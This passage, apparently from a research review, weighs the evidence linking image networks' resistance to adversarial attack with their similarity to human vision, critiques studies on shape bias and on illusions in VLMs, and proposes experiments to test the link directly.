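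Hoak and colleagues ran the largest comparison of networks' resistance to attack with their similarity to human vision. They attacked 118 networks at strengths (ε) between 0.25 and 1 and compared the results with 106 tests of how closely the networks match human or animal vision or how well they cope with damaged images. The average score for matching brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). The score for matching human behaviour explained 7%, and only under the weakest attack.

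A few individual tests predicted resistance much better, including some that use pictures with conflicting shape and texture, like the cat with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues summarise these tests as measuring selectivity for texture, but several give a higher score for following the shape, so the resistant networks were the ones that relied more on shape. This is the best hint of a link in ordinary classifiers, since these pictures, like ambiguous ones, support two answers. However, the researchers picked the strongest results from 106 tests after seeing them all, and adversarial training could cause both the resistance and the preference for shape.

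There is even less evidence for VLMs. Sun and colleagues report that some models ranked second to fourth of 15 on control images but eleventh to fifteenth on illusions, and conclude that resisting noise and resisting illusions are "orthogonal", meaning unrelated. A full reversal of the ranking, however, would mean that the two skills were opposed. The result is a reason not to predict one kind of score from another, but the study did not test the relationship between illusions and attacks, because none of the controls had been altered to attack a particular model.

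Researchers could test this directly by taking pairs of open networks that differ only in adversarial training, attacking them at several values of ε, and showing them pictures that change gradually from one animal to another. They could then check whether the resistant networks change their answers at the same points in each series as people do. They could also test networks trained with random changes, as in Feather and colleagues' study, to see whether any improvement came from adversarial training or from practice with altered images in general. In the opposite experiment, researchers would train networks on people's divided answers to the same series and measure whether the networks became harder to attack on clear photographs.
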